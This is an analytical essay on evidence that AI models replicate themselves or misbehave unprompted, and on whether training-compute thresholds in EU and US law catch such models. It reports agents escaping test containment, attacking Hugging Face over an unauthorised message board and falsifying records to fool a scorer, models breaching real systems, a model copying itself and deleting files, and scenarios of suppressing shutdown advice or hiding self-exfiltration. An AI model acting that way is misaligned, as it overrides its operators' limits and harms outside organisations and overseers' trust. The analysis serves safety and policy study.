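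The result shows that a model can choose to replicate itself to reach an assigned goal when the instructions don't mention copying. That is worrying in itself, because people often ask agents to keep things running. The result is not good evidence that the model wanted to survive. The paper describes one trial with one model and gives no success rate, so it can't show whether models trained with more compute do this more often.

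As a control, the researchers could run the same scenario with a file stating that the new version will take over every running process. If the model still copied itself as often, concern for those processes would not explain the copying.

In another scenario, the same model kept itself running when the researchers tried to stop it, but they had told it to prevent its process from being killed. Some side effects of the instructed replication trials are better evidence of uninstructed behaviour. For example, when the second machine had too little disk space, the agent deleted files already there, which the researchers had not asked it to do.

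### What triggers unsanctioned behaviour

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at AISI studied uninstructed behaviour more systematically. They tested 23 models in 11 simulated environments that allowed unsanctioned behaviour, which means acting on one's own in ways that break norms or go against human intentions. In one, an assistant that selects messages for a chief executive could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. In another, an AI security analyst could fail to report an incident involving self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of the systems that hold it. No environment tested whether the model being tested would copy itself.

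The researchers varied 12 features of the environments randomly and independently. They called six of them strategic because these affect whether unsanctioned behaviour would help an agent achieve its goals. The other six have no bearing on this. The idea comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The table gives a selection of the features.

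| Feature | Type | What varied | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Strategic | Whether the prompt gives the AI a goal | Among the largest |
| Goal conflict | Strategic | Whether the AI's values conflict with those of the humans | Among the largest |
| Threat to the AI | Strategic | Whether the AI faces replacement or restriction | Less consistent |
| Action efficacy | Strategic | Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its aim | Small |
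| Independence instruction | Non-strategic | Whether the prompt encourages acting alone or consulting humans | Among the largest |
| Date | Non-strategic | The calendar date in the scenario | No consistent direction |

They collected 628,653 samples and estimated the effect of each feature with a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, b is a baseline for the given model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one feature at its current setting. Adding 0.69 to any c doubles the odds, so a probability of 1% becomes about 2%, and a probability of 33% becomes about 50%.

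To compare the two types of feature, the researchers calculated the share of the explained behaviour that the strategic features account for:

share = (A + C − B) / 2C

A is how much the regression's fit improves with only the strategic features, B is how much it improves with only the non-strategic ones, and C is how much it improves with all 12. The formula averages the improvement from adding the strategic features before the non-strategic ones and the improvement from adding them after. If A were 60, B 50 and C 100, the share would be 55%.

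The actual share was slightly over half, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by capability and found no clear trend across the groups in how much the models responded to strategic considerations relative to everything else.

This doesn't mean that propensity stays the same as capability rises, because the study measures what triggers unsanctioned behaviour, not how often it happens. If one model's odds of misbehaving were ten times another's in every scenario, the baseline b would absorb the difference and the two models could have the same share. Järviniemi and colleagues focused on relative effects because absolute rates depend heavily on how researchers build a scenario. Their first versions typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, and they had to modify the environments until some appeared.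 They tested these changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of features to avoid favouring the explanation they expected.

### Sensitivity to goal conflicts

The most consistent trend was that more capable models responded more to goal conflicts, although individual models varied a lot. This seems to support the worry that capable models will act against people whose goals differ from theirs.

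But the effect was largest in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, and it was especially large in one environment, where an employee asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of graphics processors. When the scenario included a goal conflict, the Claude models often asked for clarification instead of sending the email. The researchers counted this as unsanctioned because the delay mattered, but they note that asking may be a harmless response to a tense situation. The Claude 4.5 models also often mentioned that they might be in a test, which makes their results harder to interpret.

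The capability groups are also a poor substitute for training compute. The researchers ranked models mainly by METR's time horizons, and used release dates and comparisons with similar models where METR had no estimate. All three Llama models ended up in the lowest group and all three Gemini models in the second, while the highest contained only Anthropic and OpenAI models. A trend across the groups could therefore reflect differences between developers. For example, adding irrelevant material to a scenario increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models but decreased it in Meta's.

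The smaller effects in the table matter more for replication. A model that copied itself to survive should respond strongly to threats of replacement and act more often when acting would work. Threats had a less consistent effect than goal conflicts, and whether the action would work made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues consider the second result some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive the models' misbehaviour, though they caution that the scenarios often signalled only subtly whether the action would work.

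### No spontaneous replication in AISI's tests

AISI's replication tests address this question more directly. In December 2025, AISI said there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate or sandbag. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, stated more broadly that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour".

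Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* also reported that no model had been observed trying to replicate itself without being told to, even though replication scores had risen steeply. This is some evidence against a close link between a model's skill at replicating and its tendency to try uninstructed, because even a model that was bad at replicating could have made a visible attempt. But AISI gave its agents specific tasks, and an agent working on an assigned task may have little reason to copy itself.

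The finding covers tests up to late 2025. In 2026, agents from two leading developers broke into other organisations' computers during tests. These break-ins cast doubt on whether the press release's broader statement holds for newer models, but not on the narrower finding about replication.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that an agent should use only that flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

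OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining limited private data. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Many of the agents had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task.

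METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to work out the flags, but expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have submitted its flag days earlier and passed.

The agents in the incident broke out of containment and tried to avoid accurate evaluation, which is clear evidence of evasion without instruction. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR reviewed contained small-scale falsified records of what an agent had done, and at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in such tampering. In the cases METR saw, their stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people. However, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts, and it warns that its analysis may have been too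 charitable.

The evidence that models replicate themselves without being told to is much weaker. In its summary, OpenAI doesn't mention any agent copying its own weights, though it doesn't explicitly deny that one did. None of the seven questions in METR's investigation was about copying weights. OpenAI explains in its technical report that agents did put a small program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched commands and returned results. A program like that contains no model, so running it on more servers is not self-replication.

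Some of the behaviour also fits poorly with a drive to survive. Agents volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their own runs while gathering information for the others. Other agents stopped working on their tasks and collected credentials and access that might help the group. This is closer to the resource-seeking that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, although they mostly did it to cheat on a test.

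These numbers are hard to turn into a measure of propensity. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack soon after it began, and a few refused on ethical grounds. But the agents did not decide independently, because they read each other's messages and took assignments from each other. The share that joined is also much lower if all agents are counted. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands, and if there were 20,000, about 6% used the message board and 3.5% joined the attack.

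METR, citing an AISI report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing, says that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. Communicating this way evades containment, but it does not involve the agents copying themselves.

### The breaches Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July, it announced that three models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to find information hidden on another machine. The prompt told them that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner,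 Irregular.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but found and broke into a real website with the same name. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, apparently treating this as part of the simulation, and 15 real systems ran the package. When an internal research model could not reach its target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. During part of its run, it identified an account it was in as unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

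These cases are weaker evidence than the Hugging Face attack about what models do without being told to, because Anthropic had asked the models to attack something and had told them that nothing was real. The internal model stopped, which suggests that knowing a target is out of bounds could lead a model to stop, but many OpenAI agents continued after recognising that their target was out of bounds. Axios does not mention any model copying its own weights. The software that ran on 15 systems was a program Mythos 5 had written, not a copy of the model.

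Three breaches in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. The rate is probably higher among runs connected to the internet, the only ones in which a model could break into a real system, but Axios does not report how many there were.

### What the incidents can show about training compute

All these incidents involve highly capable models, as one would expect if more training compute led to more misbehaviour. But neither company has published how much compute it used to train them, so outsiders cannot calculate how the risk changes with compute.

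One comparison from OpenAI involves the Hugging Face attack, in which about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to Sol and says it trained the model for persistence and collaboration between agents. If "scale" implies similar training compute, this would suggest that the difference in behaviour was due to the kind of training rather than the amount of compute. But METR's report does not give the number of agents launched with each model. If OpenAI launched 19 times as many agents with the internal model as with Sol, both kinds joined the attack at about the same rate.

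Better evidence comes from changes that don't alter the model's weights. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold and system prompt of the public ChatGPT product. The tasks also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents mainly responsible used extremely large amounts of reasoning, so inference compute probably contributed to the behaviour as well as to the skill.

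Further training can also change how likely models are to use these skills without being told to. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environments and shared data without permission. OpenAI found that the training had reinforced some of this cheating. As with evaluation awareness in o3, what the training rewarded explains the change better than the amount of compute does. OpenAI now plans to reward models for stopping safely when a task is impossible, which would use more training compute to reduce the same behaviour.

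Both companies had switched off safeguards in these tests to measure what the models could do. The incidents are therefore evidence about the models themselves, but a poor guide to how often products would behave this way.

Weaker models also had fewer opportunities to misbehave. An agent that can't get out of a sealed environment can't attack a company on the internet, so the absence of such attacks is weak evidence about whether it would attack if it could. This explanation is less convincing for Anthropic's breaches, because the tests were already connected to the internet and the models used basic techniques. An older model could perhaps have done the same, and it might even have gone unnoticed, since Anthropic found its cases only when it went looking and two of the affected organisations had not detected the activity.

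A fair comparison would give older and newer models the same impossible tasks in the same simulated network, with the same safeguards and an equally easy way out. Researchers would count attempts to leave or copy weights, not only successes, so that models that tried and failed would not appear well behaved. If the models had known training compute and similar fine-tuning, researchers could measure whether compute affects how likely models are to make such attempts without being told to.

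## Training compute as a legal and regulatory threshold

Governments that want early warning of dangerous models cannot test a model before it is trained, so several have used training compute to decide which models need closer attention. Their rules rely on the first half of the argument, that more compute brings more capability, which brings more risk.

### Where the lines are

As the European Commission's *Article 51* page explains, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

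A provider whose model is above the compute threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that the model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include a model's level of autonomy, its scalability and the tools it has access to, all of which bear on replication.

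California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure. The 10²⁶ threshold first appeared in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of safety tests. It listed the "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" among the dangers. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which combined 10²⁶ operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million.

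### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run from the planned architecture and the amount of data, so a regulator can require strong security against weight theft before training starts. A cloud provider can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its training data.

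Compute is also hard to fake. A developer can tune a model to score higher or lower on a particular benchmark without much changing its real abilities. But with a given algorithm, using less compute produces a less capable model, so a developer who cuts training compute to stay under the threshold also reduces the risk.

A threshold also spares small developers. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler assume, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one training run.

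Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve only as an "initial filter". They argue that the cruder a measure is, the lighter the requirements it triggers should be. Because compute is a crude proxy, exceeding the threshold should trigger fairly light duties such as notification and testing, plus a few precautions that the regulator can lift later. The test results should then determine which more burdensome safeguards a model needs. They compare this to the approach of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which does a full ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant's concentration exceeds a screening level.

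Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. Heim co-wrote the article, which is his most recent statement of the case considered here. It calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and adds that any law that uses one needs a mechanism for updating the number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) is stricter about the limits, saying that regulators should never use compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

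### Hooker's objections

The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to justify a fixed threshold. Better data, fine-tuning, distillation and tools have raised performance while adding little or no measured training compute. She also objects that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other figure.

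Her examples compare models by parameter count, but the laws set their thresholds in compute. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% of the parameters, and Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B. By the formula C = 6ND, though, a model with 4.5% of the parameters takes just as much compute if its developer trains it on 22 times as much text. The examples are therefore weaker evidence against a threshold based on FLOP than against one based on parameters.

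The separate US threshold for biological models supports Hooker's argument better. Executive Order 14110 set it at 10²³ operations. xTrimoPGLM used about six times that many, and Hooker saw no sign that it or other models near the threshold were clearly more dangerous than their predecessors.

She also objects that the rules do not specify how to count operations. One of her examples is the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Suppose that Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 36 trillion tokens. Counting its 10 billion active parameters gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the European threshold, while counting all 122 billion gives 2.6 × 10²⁵, which is over it. The second figure includes operations that no chip performed, so the first is the correct one under a law that counts operations. Hooker's question is harder to answer when a developer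 merges several separately trained models, or builds a product from many models that are each below the threshold.

Post-training raises a similar problem. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, which spares regulators from recounting every time someone fine-tunes a model. The EU AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, which fits current practice better.

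### How far the two sides disagree

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. Neither the executive order nor the AI Act used compute to decide which safeguards a model must have, so compute may still be a reasonable way to choose models for testing even if it is a poor measure of risk. They accept that algorithms keep improving but expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

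This answers only part of the criticism, because even a first filter has to pick out the right models, and Hooker's point about small models applies to that step too. Both sides cite the same estimate of how much a model can gain from improvements after pre-training. Hooker concludes that training compute misses much of the risk, while Heim and Koessler would allow for these gains when setting the threshold and when testing the model.

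Hooker's proposals are closer to Heim and Koessler's than the tone of their papers suggests. Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of newly released models, and an index that combines several measures instead of compute alone. Heim and Koessler also want to combine compute with capability tests, but they would use compute first and the tests second, because a regulator needs a measure it can use before training is finished.

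A percentile threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but if half of all new models could self-replicate, a rule covering the top tenth would miss most of them. Such models are a concern even when they are well behind the frontier, so the rule would also need an absolute test of the ability to self-replicate.

Hooker has since become more sceptical of scale itself. In February 2026 she said that most laboratories would not quadruple the size of their models each year because the architecture was reaching saturation, and that inference compute gives much more for the money (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*). She had a commercial interest in this view, as the $50 million was for a start-up that bets on smaller, more adaptable models. Her prediction is at least consistent with OpenAI's smaller training run for GPT-5.

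*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumes that larger pre-training runs are the main source of progress, and that recent events have undermined this assumption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a developer can use distillation to get comparable capabilities while staying below a compute threshold.

The evidence on inference compute is more favourable to thresholds. In his August 2026 analysis, Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising past a certain number of tokens in every period he examined, so using more tokens seems to improve a lightly trained model only up to a point. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the more heavily trained of two OpenAI models gained about five times as much from each extra token as the other, but on another benchmark the less heavily trained model gained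 more. He concludes that thresholds remain useful if regulators leave a margin for what inference can add.

### A test case: Qwen3.6-27B

Qwen3.6-27B, the open-weight model that copied itself in a third of the Palisade runs, allows a concrete test. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure it published for the older Qwen3 models, then:

C = 6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

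This is 58% of the European threshold and about 6% of the American one. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the compute would cost about $4 million.

The token count is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. The model would cross the European line only if Alibaba had trained it on about 62 trillion tokens, and the American line only at about 620 trillion. Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data would probably not change the result. A model with 22 billion active parameters needs about 4.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to generate each token, so it would have to generate about 95 trillion tokens to bring the total up to the European line. The total could rise much further if regulators also counted the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

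A compute threshold used as a filter misses Qwen3.6-27B. How much that matters depends on whether larger models show the same skill first. In the Palisade tests, Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from February 2026 that very likely took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, installed working copies far more often than Qwen3.6-27B did. A regulator who examined such models closely would have had reason to expect the skill in smaller ones soon.

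The compute threshold worked less well as a filter in 2024. The Qwen2.5 models that copied themselves in the Fudan tests were all below the European threshold, while OpenAI's stronger o1 model failed the company's own replication-related tasks. Anyone who tested only the largest models would have had no warning from o1's result that smaller models could copy themselves.

The EU could still designate a model like Qwen3.6-27B as posing systemic risk, but someone would first have to notice it. Technology's Legal Edge reports that a smaller variant of a larger model counts as general-purpose if the larger one does. Applying the same rule to systemic risk would cover smaller variants of models already above the compute threshold, but not a small model trained from scratch.

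Neither threshold can guarantee that models below it are unable to replicate. One counterexample is enough to refute such a guarantee, so Palisade's results mean that nobody can rule out replication from the compute figure alone. Because the targets were easy, the results don't prove that models below 10²⁵ FLOP could spread on a well-defended network.

A much lower threshold would come closer to a guarantee. MIRI's technical governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and oversight for those above 10²². By the estimate above, the agreement would have prohibited Qwen3.6-27B. It would not necessarily have prohibited Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which still copied itself in a few of the Palisade runs. That model uses only 3 billion parameters per token, so its training took about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming the same 36 trillion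 training tokens. It would have needed approval, and the outcome would have depended on whether reviewers tested for replication.

Thresholds this low are also much harder to enforce. At the same prices, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $700,000 and 10²² about $7,000. A regulator who had to supervise every $7,000 training run would lose the main practical advantage of a compute threshold, which is that it exempts nearly everyone.

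### Raising or lowering the number

The European threshold dates from 2023, and there is pressure both to raise and to lower it. Gains in algorithmic efficiency are a reason to lower it. The lowest estimate in the earlier section is that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model trained with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026 can do what took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. At sixfold a year, the figure is about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

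The number of models expected to exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a reason to raise it. In 2024, Hooker expected the Act to affect only a handful of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10²⁶. Evaluating 165 models properly would take a lot of skilled staff, and many of the models would be far behind the frontier by then.

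Governments have mostly pushed for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted this to reduce the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision and a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law.

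The European Commission has been slow to change the threshold. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months and enforcement was due to begin in August.

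The order of those priorities looks wrong for replication. Raising the compute threshold would free staff to test the most capable models, which makes sense if that is the aim. But it would also exclude more small models, and the criteria for designating a model are the main way to include them again.

### Replication in developers' own frameworks

Leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which state what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. The triggers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks are mostly levels of capability, although Hooker sees the same faith in scale there. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that OpenAI called its triggers "risk thresholds" even though they describe what a model can do.

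A framework of this kind handles Qwen3.6-27B better than a compute threshold would. A replication test would detect the skill in a model trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP as easily as in one trained with 10²⁶. Whether the finding has any consequences depends on how the framework classifies replication. According to the Palisade study, replication no longer triggers the stricter ASL-3 safeguards at Anthropic.

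OpenAI did not rate GPT-5.6 on replication itself. A High rating for cybersecurity could still lead to safeguards that also make replication harder. However, a cybersecurity rating would be a poor measure of replication ability in a model that is bad at hacking but good at installing itself on machines it is allowed to use.

One reason to treat replication as part of a broader category is that an agent that copies itself but cannot break into systems, obtain money or avoid removal may do little harm. Another is that developers have limited time for tests. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because a user can supply the machines and login details, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights if the copies cause problems.

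Capability test results depend on the scaffold, the token budget and whether the model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. None of these changes the amount of compute used to train the model. This is a good reason to keep a compute filter even if compute is a poor predictor of replication, since a surprisingly low replication score from a heavily trained model warrants further testing.

The frameworks also bind only the companies that adopt them, and a company can rewrite its own. The replication results for Qwen3.6-27B came from Palisade, an outside laboratory, which tested the model after its weights were available to download.
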